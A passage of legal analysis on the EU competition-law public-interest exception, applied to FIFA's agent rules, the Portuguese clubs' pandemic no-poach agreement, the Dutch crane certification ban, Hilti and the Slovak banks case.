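The Court rejected FIFA's purely economic aim of correcting anomalies in the market for agents' services. It accepted the aims of upholding professional standards, protecting inexperienced players, preventing unethical conduct and keeping squads together during a season. According to Batchelor and colleagues, these aims can be legitimate even if they have no direct link with sporting competitions.

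*ROGON* relied on the connection between agents and the integrity of matches, but protecting a teenager from a dishonest agent is worthwhile whether or not it improves the football. A private regulator can therefore pursue a public interest that concerns the people who deal with its industry, without having to show that doing so improves its central product.

A federation also cannot justify an economic aim by calling it ethical. Macfarlanes note that the Mainz court must check whether FIFA's rules genuinely serve the accepted aims or have been diverted to economic goals. FIFA can still make its economic arguments under the Article 101(3) exemption. The Court indicated that limiting agents' ability to profit from market anomalies might produce efficiency gains, but FIFA would also have to meet the exemption's other conditions.

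### Which rules survived

The Court was fairly receptive to the ban on multiple representation, which generally stops an agent from acting for several parties to the same transfer. A club selling a player wants a high transfer fee, while the player may prefer a lower one that leaves the buyer more money for his wages. An agent who works for both cannot give each undivided loyalty. FIFA allowed an agent to represent both the player and the buying club if they expressly agreed. Withers' *The FIFA Football Agent Regulations under scrutiny by the Court of Justice* describes the aim of preventing such conflicts as ethical and professional, and thus distinct from purely competitive considerations. The Dutch Bar had a closely similar concern about lawyers who share a firm with auditors.

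Unlike lawyers' minimum fees, which prevent a cheaper lawyer from offering a lower price, FIFA's cap on agents' fees did not count as a restriction by object. White & Case attribute this to the cap not being a rigid ceiling and leaving room for competition on price and quality. FIFA set it as a percentage of the player's annual pay or of the transfer fee, so the maximum rises with the value of the deal. Chaparro Yedro adds in *El TJUE y el reglamento sobre agentes de fútbol* that the quality of an agent's work can still influence the fee below the maximum.

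The cap still deserves close examination because clubs, which are indirect members of FIFA, buy agents' services. If a federation of building companies capped what its members paid architects, most competition lawyers would suspect a buyers' cartel. The Court thought FIFA's cap could help prevent agents from acting against their clients' interests. This is plausible, since an agent who expects a huge fee from one club has a reason to recommend that club. But the ban on multiple representation addresses some of the same conflicts, and disclosing fees to the client might address others. The Mainz court has to decide whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and it could reasonably ask FIFA for evidence that the ban and disclosure are not enough without the cap.

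The Court rejected a FIFA rule under which an agent could lose money already earned. Suppose an agent negotiates a player's four-year contract and is paid in yearly instalments. If the player moves to another club with a different agent after two years, the first agent could lose the remaining instalments despite having no part in the move. The Court considered the rule arbitrary and harmful enough to be a restriction by object.

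The rule on approaching players failed for similar reasons. If a player had an exclusive contract with an agent, other agents could approach the player only in the contract's last two months. The current agent could renegotiate at any time, and so could secure a new contract before rivals were allowed to approach. The Court also classified this rule as a restriction by object. The unequal treatment undermined FIFA's claim that the rule gave players a clear period in which to choose an agent. The rule did not qualify for exemption under Article 101(3) either, because a rule that treated agents so unequally could not produce efficiency gains.

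The Court was more favourable to some of FIFA's disclosure rules. FIFA can require agents to upload information so that it can check whether they comply. But the regulations also provided for disclosing details of all transactions involving agents, which would have let competitors see one another's fees. The Court thought anonymised figures could achieve the same aim. An industry body that can justify collecting commercial data for supervision should therefore still be careful about sharing it with the firms it supervises.

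### When the regulator is also dominant

A federation that escapes Article 101 through the exception may still face Article 102 of the Treaty, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The powers that make self-regulation effective can also make a private body dominant, and so subject to stricter scrutiny. FIFA does not sell agents' services, but the Court found that it can be dominant on the market for them because it makes the rules, supervises compliance and punishes breaches.

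White & Case report two ways in which FIFA could abuse that position. It could use its powers to steer competition among agents to reflect the economic interests of clubs and leagues. It could also impose unfair terms, if a reasonably capable federation would have achieved the same aims with rules significantly less harmful to agents. Chaparro Yedro considers the warning about clubs' interests one of the parts of the judgment most relevant to the future. That warning directly addresses the weakness of a private regulator without a public mandate, which is that nobody outside the industry has made sure its rules serve anyone else.

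The Mainz court must apply these tests to FIFA's regulations. FIFA says it consulted agents widely before adopting the regulations, and after the judgment it promised to invite agents' representatives to a meeting to seek an agreed solution. A new transfer system is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If agents have real influence over its rules, FIFA will find it easier to show that the rules do more than reduce clubs' costs.

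## Portuguese football clubs acting with their league: an agreement instead of a rule

The German football federation and FIFA adopted formal regulations as associations. In *CD Tondela*, decided ten weeks before *ROGON*, the Court of Justice considered a much less formal agreement. Portuguese clubs had agreed in video calls not to hire certain players, apparently with their league's support. The Portuguese competition authority and the European Commission argued that the public-interest exception could not cover such an agreement. The Court held that it could, although the clubs may still lose the case.

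### Two video calls in April 2020

The Liga Portuguesa de Futebol Profissional is a private non-profit association that runs the top two divisions of Portuguese football. Its ordinary members are clubs (*Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou*, 2025). According to the CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the league regulates professional competitions under powers that the Portuguese Football Federation delegated to it.

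On 12 March 2020, the league suspended the season because of the pandemic, with ten fixtures left in each division. Nobody knew when play would resume, and many players' contracts ran out on 30 June. By 7 April, the league and the players' union had agreed to extend those contracts until the last match, but they could not agree on pay cuts.

That same day, the presidents of the First Division clubs held a video call with the league's president and announced that no club would hire a player who unilaterally ended his contract because of difficulties caused by the pandemic or by a longer season. Second Division clubs joined them after a call on 8 April. For example, a player who ended his contract because his club had temporarily laid him off could look for a club abroad, but no club that had joined the agreement would sign him.

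The competition authority learned of the agreement from the league's own press releases. On 26 May 2020, it suspended the agreement for 90 days, and the league and the clubs accepted this. In April 2022, it fined the league and all 31 clubs, 18 in the First Division and 13 in the Second, a total of €11.3 million. The league and 27 clubs appealed to Portugal's specialist competition court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

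The authority wrote in a note published as the OECD's *Competition and Professional Sports* (2023) that it thought the clubs wanted to reduce salaries after the dispute with the union, and did so by making it less attractive for players to leave. The clubs said they wanted to protect the championship. Both accounts could be true, because an agreement that stops players from moving keeps squads stable and also weakens the players' bargaining position.

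### Why the form of the agreement did not matter

The authority and the Commission argued that the exception covers only rules that count as decisions of an association. The league had not adopted such a rule. Shardlow-Wrest, King and Lightbown (2026), in *Sunny side up*, stress that the case was about the agreement between the clubs, not a decision the league had taken as a regulator.

In paragraph 95, the Court rejected this limit and held that the exception applies to any conduct by which an association and its member undertakings coordinate among themselves, "irrespective of what form that coordination may take". It relied on the wording of its earlier judgments, where it had stated that not every agreement between undertakings or decision of an association falls within the prohibition. If the exception had covered only decisions, there would have been no reason to mention agreements.

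Article 101(1) prohibits both agreements and decisions by associations, so it would be strange if only decisions could be justified. Club presidents who reach an agreement could have voted for the same text as a league regulation a week later, and it would have restricted players just as much. The narrower view, that only an association's rules can be justified, has some merit because an association usually has to follow a procedure in its statutes. That procedure may give members time to object and leave a record of the reasons, while club presidents can reach an agreement in an afternoon. But the Court can deal with a hasty or poorly reasoned agreement under the necessity test, where the clubs have to produce evidence.

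### Firms with no association behind them

Paragraph 95 refers to coordination between an association and its members. If this wording defines the scope of the exception, it would exclude firms that act without an association. For example, three furniture makers that agreed among themselves to stop using a toxic glue could not plead the exception, but they could have done so if the chairman of their trade association had taken part.

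The Court probably did not intend this. It was answering an objection about clubs that had acted with their league, so it had no reason to consider firms that had not. The general formula in paragraph 91 refers simply to agreements between undertakings. When the Court repeated the formula in *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026), it added concerted practices, which do not require an association either.

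Firms without an association can therefore probably plead the exception, but *CD Tondela* does not settle the point because the Court's formal answer concerns clubs that acted "in collaboration with the national sporting association concerned". According to Ashurst's *Moving the goalposts*, it is unclear whether a similar agreement without the association's support would be treated the same way. Ashurst thinks such an agreement might be more likely to be classified as a restriction by object and less likely to qualify for the exception.

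### What the league's endorsement adds

The Court's comments on the league's role are hard to reconcile. It first said that the clubs' agreement could not be equated with a sporting association's own rules, because under competition law each firm must decide its own policy. It then noted that the league's president had been present and that the league might have supported or even endorsed the agreement, a point the Portuguese court has to check. It did not explain what should follow if the league had.

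In Wolters Kluwer's *The Tondela Judgment*, Giorgio Monti, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, criticises this omission. He asks whether the league's support makes the agreement attributable to the league or is evidence that the agreement was not a restriction by object. He adds that if the agreement had been a decision of the league, the Court would have had to consider the governance criteria from its European Super League judgment. Those criteria require, for example, that a federation's rules on approving new competitions be transparent and non-discriminatory. The league's support might therefore create obligations as well as help the clubs.

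The league's endorsement brings the clubs within even the narrowest reading of paragraph 95. It also makes their explanation somewhat more plausible, since the league was responsible for finishing the season and knew what would disrupt it. But the clubs are the league's ordinary members, so its approval is not an independent check on what they want. Support from the players' union would have been much better evidence. The union was negotiating with the league at the time, but it was not a party to the agreement on hiring. The endorsement also did not protect the league, which the authority fined along with the clubs.

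### A league compared with a trade association

Paragraph 95 refers to an "association of undertakings" without requiring it to regulate anything, so an ordinary trade association fits the description as well as a football league does. A federation of plumbing companies could therefore cite the paragraph to argue that an informal agreement with its members is eligible for the exception.

The difference appears earlier, when a court decides whether the agreement is a restriction by object. The Court has long accepted that sporting associations may make common rules for their competitions, including some rules on how clubs put their squads together. Clubs also need their rivals in a way that most businesses do not, because a club with no opponents has nothing to sell. The Portuguese authority itself accepted in its OECD note that participants in a tournament do not benefit from excluding the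 others.

The Portuguese state also gave sports associations some responsibility. In a decree-law of 23 April 2020, the government allowed them to amend their regulations for the disrupted season. In another decree-law in 2021, it asked the league and the national federation to propose terms for selling clubs' broadcasting rights jointly, subject to the competition authority's approval. Both measures came after the video calls and neither authorised an agreement on hiring, but they show that the government regarded the league as more than a lobby group. A trade association may be unable to point to similar measures when a court examines the context of its members' agreement.

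Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment helps bodies outside football. Macfarlanes' *How to justify a no-poach agreement* says the judgment arguably gives more scope than earlier cases to justify restrictive rules on grounds of sporting integrity. In *Can a No-Poach Agreement Be Justified?* (2026), Clifford Chance expects the bar to be exceptionally high for most sectors outside a crisis, and adds that sport differs from other sectors. Clifford Chance seems right about the outcome for most trade associations, but these associations would mostly fail on the classification or the evidence, not because the exception is unavailable to them.

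### Why the agreement may still be a restriction by object

The Court's press office announced in *Competition* (2026) that the agreement "can potentially be compatible with EU law". Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a 'By-Object' Restriction?* (2026) warns against overstating this. Under paragraph 89 of the judgment, the Portuguese court must treat the agreement as a restriction by object unless it can give specific reasons not to.

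The clubs start from a weak position because no-poach agreements resemble agreements to share out sources of supply. Players lose the chance to offer their services to other clubs, which weakens their bargaining power and can lower wages even if the clubs have not agreed on pay.

The pandemic does not excuse the agreement by itself, but the Portuguese court must take account of how the pandemic affected competition between clubs. If players had been free to move, richer clubs could have strengthened their squads before the last ten fixtures and weakened their rivals. Some of the poorer clubs might not have had the money to replace the players they lost.

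Ashurst read the judgment as suggesting that the agreement is unlikely to be a restriction by object, because the Court emphasised the unusual context and the benefit of stable squads. Clifford Chance read it as creating a rebuttable presumption against the clubs. The Court's formal answer supports Clifford Chance's reading, although its discussion of the facts is more sympathetic to the clubs than that answer. Competition Bulletin (2026) points out that looking closely at context could also lead courts to classify more agreements as restrictions by object.

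Some of the facts weaken the clubs' case. The Court described the agreement as limiting the recruitment of both players whose contracts were about to expire and players who ended their contracts themselves. But the clubs mentioned only the second group in their announcement, and the union had already agreed to extend the expiring contracts. The Court also accepted that a player may have a valid reason to leave mid-season, such as unpaid wages. The clubs made no exception for this in the announcement, so it seemed to cover a player whose club had stopped paying him because of the pandemic.

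If the Portuguese court finds a restriction by effect instead, the clubs will have to show that the agreement was suitable, necessary and proportionate. Ensuring that a season runs properly is a legitimate aim, but the court has already doubted that the agreement was necessary. The authority suggested two alternatives: bargaining with the players, collectively or individually, or opening a special transfer window just before the restart so that clubs could replace anyone who had left.

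Emiliou was more favourable to the clubs. According to Ashurst, he found it hard to identify equally effective but less restrictive measures in such an emergency, and considered the effect on players "relatively minor". They could sign for a foreign club at any time, or for another Portuguese club after the season. However, the announcement itself did not say when the ban would end. A transfer window would have let clubs fill gaps, though it might also have let the richest clubs buy the best replacements. The Portuguese court will have to decide which problem was worse. Shardlow-Wrest and colleagues reported on 21 May 2026 that the case was still pending there.

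### Aims that favour competition and aims that are neutral

In paragraphs 86 to 88, the Court distinguished two kinds of aim that a restrictive agreement can have besides restricting competition. Pro-competitive aims improve or protect competition itself, while neutral aims may be legitimate but have no bearing on competition.

The clubs' agreement restricted competition for players, but the Court accepted that it also aimed to protect competition on the pitch. A championship is supposed to show which team is best over a season. If a team loses half its players with ten matches left, its results before and after are hard to compare. A court considers this pro-competitive aim when deciding whether the agreement is harmful enough to be a restriction by object. The Court called the position "fundamentally different" where the additional aim is legitimate but neutral, since such an aim does not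 decide the classification.

Monti sees no difference between the pro-competitive aim of keeping squads stable and the public-interest aim of ensuring that competitions run properly. In football the two hardly differ, because a fair championship is both a form of competition and something the public values. The clubs can use the same aim first to contest how the agreement is classified and then to justify it. The distinction therefore looks artificial in *CD Tondela*, but it has real consequences for bodies outside sport.

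Even in football, the pro-competitive aim is open to challenge. Monti observes that three clubs have won all but two Portuguese championships since 1936, so the competition was already not very balanced. *Tondela Ruling* (2026), on the legal blog Derecho Mercantil España, rejects the idea that leagues need restrictions to stay balanced, and criticises the Court for now exempting "benign cartels" from Article 101(1). It argues for assessing them under the Article 101(3) exemption instead, which would give the clubs a harder case to prove. The Portuguese authority doubted that consumers would gain anything from lower wages, since clubs were unlikely to cut ticket prices and nobody could attend matches anyway.

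A Lithuanian case will test how far the argument goes. According to the Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania, the country's basketball league and its clubs ended their season at a board meeting on 13 March 2020. The competition authority found that they had also agreed there not to pay players for the rest of the season. A European University Institute summary says that a lower court annulled the authority's decision in 2022, finding too little evidence of an agreement. Citing *Meca-Medina*, the court also criticised the authority for not examining whether the alleged agreement was necessary. The Supreme Administrative Court then referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Lithuanian clubs have a weaker argument than the Portuguese ones because they had no matches left to protect. Saving a club from bankruptcy may be a good reason to cut wages, but it is harder to describe as an aim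 that favours competition.

### What this means for a body whose only aim is safety

Safety is normally a neutral aim. Suppose the plumbers' federation and its members agree that none of them will hire a plumber whom another member has dismissed for dangerous gas work. This might prevent explosions, but it also limits where some plumbers can work, much as the clubs' agreement did. Preventing explosions does not make plumbing companies compete harder, so the federation cannot rely on it in the way the clubs relied on stable squads. The federation's evidence on safety is central to its defence if a court finds only a restriction by effect, but however good that evidence is, the federation loses the exception if the court classifies the agreement as a restriction by object.

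A body of this kind should therefore pay close attention to what its agreement restricts. The federation would be in a better position if the ban applied only to plumbers who had failed an independent test and ended as soon as they passed. The agreement would then look less like employers dividing up the workforce.

The federation could also try to show that its agreement favours competition, because a common standard would let households compare plumbers on quality. This might help with the classification, but the aim is economic, so after *RRC Sports* it cannot support the exception. To show that the agreement serves the public interest, the federation would have to prove the argument about explosions as well, whereas the Portuguese clubs can rely on the fairness of the championship for both purposes.

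It might argue instead that one serious explosion would frighten customers away from the whole trade, just as an unfair championship would drive away spectators. That comparison is weaker because plumbing companies can compete for customers without a common safety standard, even if some do dangerous work, whereas football clubs cannot complete a meaningful championship if the teams change substantially before the end.

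## Dutch crane hirers and Slovak banks: private firms that policed their own market

The Portuguese clubs acted with a league that held regulatory powers, but no law gave a regulatory task to the two bodies that policed crane hire in the Netherlands. These were a trade association, the Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanverhuurbedrijven (FNK), and a private certification institute, the Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK). From 1991 SCK prohibited the firms it certified from hiring cranes from firms it had not certified, and it defended the ban as a way to guarantee safety and quality. The European Commission fined both bodies in 1995, and the Court of First Instance upheld its findings in 1997.

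The judgment came five years before *Wouters*, so SCK could not plead the public-interest exception. But its arguments were much the same as those a trade association would make under the exception today. The Court rejected them partly because enforcing the law is a task for public authorities, a principle that also appears in cases about a maker of nail guns and about three Slovak banks.

### The institute and the association behind it

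Crane-hire firms often rent cranes from one another. According to the Court of First Instance's *Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission* (1997), a mobile crane works within a radius of about 50 kilometres, and clients order one very shortly before the job. If a firm in Utrecht gets an evening order for a site near Maastricht, it will probably hire a crane from a firm close to the site. Under the ban, a certified firm could do this only if the local firm was also certified.

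Representatives of crane-hire firms and their clients founded SCK in the mid-1980s, on FNK's initiative. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 November 1995* (1995) describes how closely FNK controlled SCK. Until December 1987, FNK's executive committee appointed SCK's whole board and could dismiss it. After that, the board filled its own vacancies, but until June 1994 it had to follow FNK's recommendations for the half of the seats that belonged to the industry. The Commission concluded that the board, which decided by simple majority, could not take any decision without FNK's approval. The two bodies also shared an address, a secretariat and, until 1993, a telephone number.

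Clients also had a say, since Shell and the chemical company DSM had representatives on the Committee of Experts that drew up the certification requirements. SCK argued that this ensured that clients received a fair share of the benefits. The Commission thought the clients' involvement made the ban more harmful, because it put certified firms in a better position to win the largest contracts. Shell and the Dutch railways had instructed their staff to use only SCK-certified firms. The clients may well have represented their own interest in safe cranes, but they had little reason to defend the firms that the ban excluded.

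### What official accreditation was worth

In January 1989 the Raad voor de Certificatie, the Dutch authority that accredits certification bodies, recognised that SCK met the European standard for certifiers. The Dutch state had subsidised SCK from 1985 to 1987. SCK told the Court that the Netherlands deliberately left the monitoring of legal requirements to the industry as far as possible.

SCK could therefore claim some official approval. Its accreditation confirmed that it was competent to check firms against a list of requirements, but did not make it a recognised regulator or give it responsibility for crane safety in general. The Commission said that accreditation gave SCK no authority to breach competition law.

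SCK also argued that its accreditation required the ban, because the criteria obliged a certifier to ensure that firms met its conditions even when they used subcontractors. When a Dutch court made SCK suspend the ban in 1992, the accreditation authority recorded that SCK no longer met this criterion. But according to the Commission, SCK could have met it without the ban by having certified firms check subcontractors themselves, for example by asking for the crane's test certificate. Like the Portuguese accountants' order, SCK had itself chosen a restrictive way to meet an obligation.

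### Why the ban restricted competition

SCK claimed that competition law did not apply to it because a neutral supervisor carries on no economic activity. The Court of First Instance disagreed, because joining the scheme was optional, SCK set the criteria itself, and it issued certificates only to firms that paid a subscription. SCK was therefore selling a service, which made it an undertaking.

The Commission had acknowledged that a ban like SCK's might not restrict competition if the certification scheme was completely open, independent and transparent, and accepted equivalent guarantees from other schemes. It found that SCK's scheme was not completely open and did not accept equivalent guarantees. The Court agreed that both points were relevant and that the Commission had the facts right.

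Until September 1987 only FNK members could obtain a certificate. From then until January 1992 other firms could apply, but they paid roughly three times as much as members. SCK explained the discount as compensation for secretarial work that FNK did for it. The Court replied that the discount still put foreign firms at a disadvantage, because FNK admitted only firms established in the Netherlands. Until October 1993 certified firms also had to use FNK's general conditions, including foreign firms that could not join FNK.

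SCK did not accept equivalent guarantees even from the official inspector. Keboma, a foundation that the social affairs ministry had set up in 1982, inspected cranes before their first use, again after three years and then every two years. Certified firms still could not hire a crane that had passed Keboma's inspection if its owner had no SCK certificate. The Court held that a wish to maintain quality cannot justify refusing a firm that offers equivalent guarantees, and that such a refusal protects certified firms from competition.

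SCK answered that no comparable private scheme existed, so it had nothing to recognise. It added that, on the Commission's reasoning, nobody could set up the first certification scheme in an industry. The argument is fair for private schemes, but it does not explain why SCK ignored the public scheme.

The founders' motives did not help SCK either. At an FNK regional meeting in 1983, one participant called a certification institute "a very healthy thing" that should affect prices. The Court inferred that those present hoped for higher prices, not more competition.

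### What the scheme added to public safety rules

SCK argued in the alternative that its scheme deserved an Article 101(3) exemption because it improved on public regulation. It said it checked compliance with the law more actively than Keboma did, and that some of its requirements went beyond the law.

On the first claim, the Court held that ensuring compliance with legal requirements is "in principle the task of public authorities and not of private bodies", except where the authorities have decided to entrust the monitoring to a private body. The Dutch authorities had not transferred any of their powers to SCK, which had set up its own parallel system.

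The Court also found that SCK had not shown any gap in the public inspections that made a private system necessary. SCK had operated for years before it introduced the ban, and its counsel conceded at the hearing that no client had complained in that time about a certified firm using a crane hired from an uncertified one. This was probably the most damaging fact in the case, since it suggested that no one had noticed the problem the ban was meant to address.

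From January 1993, EU law exempted new cranes with an EC mark and a declaration of conformity from Keboma's first inspection. SCK continued to check new cranes against Dutch law and told the Court that its role had grown as Keboma's shrank. The Court saw these checks as a way of restoring trade barriers that the EU legislature had meant to remove. A private body therefore cannot assume that legislators left a task undone by accident, because they may have decided that nobody should do it.

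The second claim failed because of SCK's earlier statements to the Commission. When it notified its rules in 1992, SCK said that its requirements largely matched those of Dutch law, with only three exceptions: solvency and minimum liquidity, third-party insurance, and the use of FNK's conditions. It later produced a longer list. The Court held that an extra requirement adds value only if it helps to achieve the scheme's objective of greater safety for clients, and SCK had not explained how its extra requirements did so. A firm with healthy finances may be more likely to replace a worn cable, but SCK had to make and support that argument.

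On the exemption, the Court asked only whether the Commission had made a manifest error, a standard that gives the Commission considerable latitude. It did not find that SCK's scheme was useless.

### The fines

FNK was fined ECU 11.5 million (the ECU was the euro's forerunner) for a different practice. Its rules required members to charge "reasonable" rates, and it published recommended rates, which were generally above the market. Members also agreed on what to charge one another for cranes. These agreed rates discouraged discounts, because a firm that undercut the others would attract more work than its own cranes could do and would have to hire extra ones at the agreed rate. FNK had introduced the system after many insolvencies in the trade.

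The Commission fined SCK ECU 300,000, more than its turnover of about ECU 288,750 in the previous year. The Court thought this disproportionate and reduced the fine to ECU 100,000. Because SCK was an undertaking and not an association of undertakings, the Commission could not justify the amount by the turnover of the firms SCK certified. The Commission could take the turnover of FNK's members into account, since FNK was an association with power to bind them.

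### How the crane case might be decided now

After *ROGON*, SCK could plead the public-interest exception even though it had no mandate. The Commission had treated participation in SCK's scheme as an agreement or a decision by an association, and the exception covers both. FNK could not use it to defend its rates, which amounted to price-fixing.

The ban is harder to classify. An agreement not to deal with outsiders can resemble a boycott, and the 1983 minutes would support a finding that SCK had meant to raise prices. But *ROGON* establishes that regulating dealings with outsiders is not in itself a restriction by object. The Commission also judged the ban in the context of the certification scheme and described how it had impeded other firms' access to the market. SCK would have a reasonable chance of persuading a court to treat the ban as a restriction by effect.

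SCK would probably still lose on necessity. Preventing crane accidents is a legitimate aim, but SCK could have accepted Keboma's certificates as proof that a crane met the legal requirements, let certified firms check their subcontractors against a list prepared in advance, or lifted the ban where a client had expressly agreed to an uncertified crane. SCK objected that ad hoc checks were the opposite of systematic certification, and that its certificate would lose credibility if some jobs fell below the standard. A court would take this objection more seriously if SCK could show that certified firms checked subcontractors badly.

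The main difference would be in the reasoning. In 1997 the Court said that SCK could not justify the ban by proving it necessary to keep the scheme coherent, because the scheme itself was incompatible with competition law. Today a court would probably assess the ban together with the conditions for obtaining a certificate, since the ban does more harm if certificates are hard to get. It would not have to judge the scheme as a whole, and SCK could defend a rule on the competence of crane operators even if the court struck down the ban.

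### Hilti and its competitors' nails

The Court cited its own judgment in *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991) when it held that enforcement belongs to public authorities. Hilti made nail guns, which use an explosive cartridge to drive nails into materials such as concrete, and held 70% to 80% of the market for nails that fitted them. Two smaller companies, Eurofix and Bauco, sold compatible nails in the United Kingdom. Hilti made these difficult to use by supplying cartridge strips only to customers who also bought its own nails. In 1987 the Commission fined Hilti ECU 6 million for abusing a dominant position.

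Hilti defended itself on grounds of safety. It submitted laboratory reports on its rivals' nails and legal opinions on a manufacturer's duty of care. Hilti could reasonably fear being held liable if a nail shattered in one of its guns and injured a customer.

The Court of First Instance did not decide whether the nails were dangerous. It noted that Hilti had never asked the British authorities for a ruling on them. Hilti argued that going to the authorities or the courts would have harmed its rivals more than its own measures did. The Court rejected this argument. If the authorities had agreed with Hilti and banned the nails, its rivals would have lost nothing they had a right to. If the authorities had disagreed, Hilti would have found it difficult to keep making its allegations.

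The Commission had further reasons to doubt Hilti's motives. Hilti had told its salesmen not to criticise the rival nails in writing, had never raised its concerns with the two companies and had not taken basic steps to warn users.

In *Hilti*, the Court noted that the United Kingdom had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities with the power to enforce them. It concluded that a dominant firm should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products that, "rightly or wrongly", it considers dangerous. The Court therefore did not decide what a firm may do about a danger that no law or authority covers. The judgment also concerned the rules on dominant firms, which are stricter than those for other firms acting alone. The crane case extended the principle to a private body with a much smaller market share, since SCK's certified firms accounted for about 37% of Dutch crane hire.

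### The Slovak banks and the unlicensed rival

Akcenta, a Czech company, exchanged foreign currency for customers in Slovakia without handling cash. To do this, it needed accounts with Slovak banks. Nosa, an official of the Slovak competition authority, explains in the presentation *Relevant practice of national Competition Authorities and national Courts* (2017) that Akcenta could offer a better exchange rate to customers who had an account at the same bank as Akcenta.

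Three banks, which together held 56% of the market for current accounts, agreed in May 2007 to close Akcenta's accounts and not to open new ones. The competition authority believed they were unhappy that Akcenta had reduced their profits. It fined them about €10.2 million in total, according to the CJEU's press release *An agreement intended to exclude a competitor* (2013). One of the banks, Slovenská sporiteľňa, went to court, and the Slovak Supreme Court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

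The bank argued that Akcenta could not count as a competitor because it had no Slovak licence and was therefore operating illegally. The banks also told the competition authority that they had met only to inform one another about the illegality and to protect their clients, but the authority's inspectors found communications between the banks that contradicted this.

The Court of Justice held in February 2013 that it made no difference whether Akcenta was operating illegally. The banks' agreement was a restriction by object, and none of them had challenged the legality of Akcenta's business before the authority began to investigate. The Court added that enforcing legal requirements is "for public authorities and not private undertakings or associations of undertakings", and explained that applying the law may require complex assessments (passage reproduced in Sanchez-Graells, *CJEU prevents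 competitors from taking the law into their hands (C-68/12)*). Akcenta, for example, had a licence from the Czech National Bank, and the banks that wanted its customers were not entitled to decide whether it also needed a Slovak one.

The agreement did not seem to qualify for exemption under Article 101(3) either. Even if the banks had wanted to make Akcenta obey Slovak law, they should have complained to the competent authorities instead of removing it from the market themselves.

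Sanchez-Graells welcomes the principle but thinks the ruling may be too blunt. He would have allowed an exemption in extreme cases, such as when a market might change irreversibly if established firms did nothing. He has a point, since regulators can be slow. But such an exemption would not have helped these banks, which kept their agreement going for two years without challenging Akcenta's legality. The law firm Kinstellar thinks it is unclear whether the Court meant to leave some leeway for a firm that does challenge its rival's legality, but doubts that courts would approve joint action to drive out an unlicensed competitor, however well meant. The Slovak courts upheld the competition authority's decision, although Nosa noted in 2017 that one bank's case was still pending.

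Since their agreement was a restriction by object, the banks could not plead the public-interest exception today either.

### Whether the principle survives the 2026 rulings

There is a good argument that these cases matter less than they seem to. In each, firms excluded competitors: Hilti's rivals sold nails, Akcenta exchanged currency, and the uncertified firms hired out cranes. The judges therefore had good reason to distrust the excluding firms' claims about safety and legality. The situation is quite different when a group of firms adopts a standard for its own conduct and does not use it to shut anyone out.

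The 2026 rulings strengthen this argument. The CJEU's *The regulations of the German Football Association (DFB)* (2026), a press release on *ROGON*, says that the federation's rules on agents are addressed to members but "regulate the use of the services of third-party companies". SCK's ban on hiring from uncertified firms also fits that description. In 1997 the Court held it against SCK that the state had not entrusted it with any monitoring. A court would find it difficult to treat this as decisive now that the exception does not require a mandate.

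The argument is right about who may plead the exception, but it does not refute the principle. None of the older judgments made a public mandate a condition of the exception, which did not exist in 1991 or 1997. In the crane case, the Court used the principle to assess what the scheme contributed. In the Slovak case, the Court mentioned the principle as an additional remark about an agreement it had already found to be a restriction by object. The 2026 rulings did not have to overrule any of this.

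The principle now seems to be part of the necessity test. If an authority can act on a danger once somebody reports it, reporting it restricts competition less than a joint refusal to deal. The Court reasoned similarly about road safety in the Italian haulage case. A firm or association that complained to the authority first, and can show that the authority did not act or lacked the power to act, is in a much better position than Hilti or the banks were.

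The principle is weaker where there is no law to enforce. Suppose crane firms found that a new type of remote control sometimes failed in heavy rain, and no regulation covered the fault. If they agreed not to use the device until the manufacturer fixed it, they would not be taking over an inspector's job. The absence of national rules on agents helped FIFA in *Piau* for a similar reason. But the crane firms would have to prove the danger without a statute to support them, and explain why each firm could not stop using the device on its own.

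A standard that firms adopt only for themselves can also exclude others. SCK's certificate was voluntary, but large clients insisted on it, so a firm without one lost work even before the ban. A court would want to know who could meet the standard, how much that would cost, and whether the firms that wrote it had made it easier for themselves to meet.

### The record of ordinary trade associations

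No EU court appears to have upheld a restriction by an ordinary trade association under the public-interest exception, before or after the 2026 rulings. The bodies that have succeeded are the Dutch Bar and the International Olympic Committee. The cases of the German football federation and FIFA are still before national courts.

Some lawyers still describe the exception in terms that would exclude a trade association. Hogan Lovells, analysing *CD Tondela*, say it covers agreements "within the umbrella of a professional or sporting body". That accurately describes where the courts have applied the exception, but the formula in *ROGON* is not limited to such bodies.

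The lack of a successful case is only weak evidence that trade associations cannot use the exception. The Court of Justice has not ruled on it often, and competition authorities have little reason to pursue an association whose safety standard harms nobody. An association with a good standard may instead argue that the standard does not restrict competition, as the Commission was prepared to accept for a fully open certification scheme. Still, a trade association that pleaded the exception now would have no direct precedent to rely on.

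SCK came fairly close to an acceptable rule in March 1996, when it agreed with the Commission on a temporary version of the ban while its case was pending. Certified firms could hire any crane with a valid certificate from SCK or from another qualified body, Dutch or foreign, that clearly applied equivalent criteria. They could also hire an uncertified crane if written documents showed that the client did not mind. The excluded firms that had joined the case on the Commission's side asked the Court to rule on the new version as well. The Court declined because SCK had adopted that version after the decision under review.

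## What the Court looked at in each body

Only the Dutch Bar and the International Olympic Committee have so far successfully defended a rule under the public-interest exception. The table below compares the Bar with the bodies that have not.

| Body | Legal basis | Membership | State control | Conflict of interest | May it plead the exception? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Bar | Statute with rule-making power | Compulsory for lawyers | Crown could annul rules but not write them | Members could lose clients to accountancy groups | Yes | Ban accepted |
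| OTOC (Portuguese accountants) | Decree-law with duty to organise training | Compulsory for accountants | None over the training rules | Sold training and approved rival trainers | Yes in 2013, doubtful today | Failed on necessity |
| Italian geologists | Statute with power to set fees on request | Compulsory for geologists | Order approved its own code | Members earned the fees | Yes in 2013; not today if the code fixes minimum fees | Left to Italian court |
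| Italian haulage committee | Law gave it the task of setting minimum costs | Eight industry members, two officials | No review of its figures | Members represented hauliers and customers | Left open in 2014; not today, because it fixed prices | Safety argument failed |
| FIFA and German federation | Private statutes only | Associations, with clubs as indirect members | None | Clubs buy the agents' services | Yes, except for restrictions by object | Two FIFA rules failed; most others before national courts |
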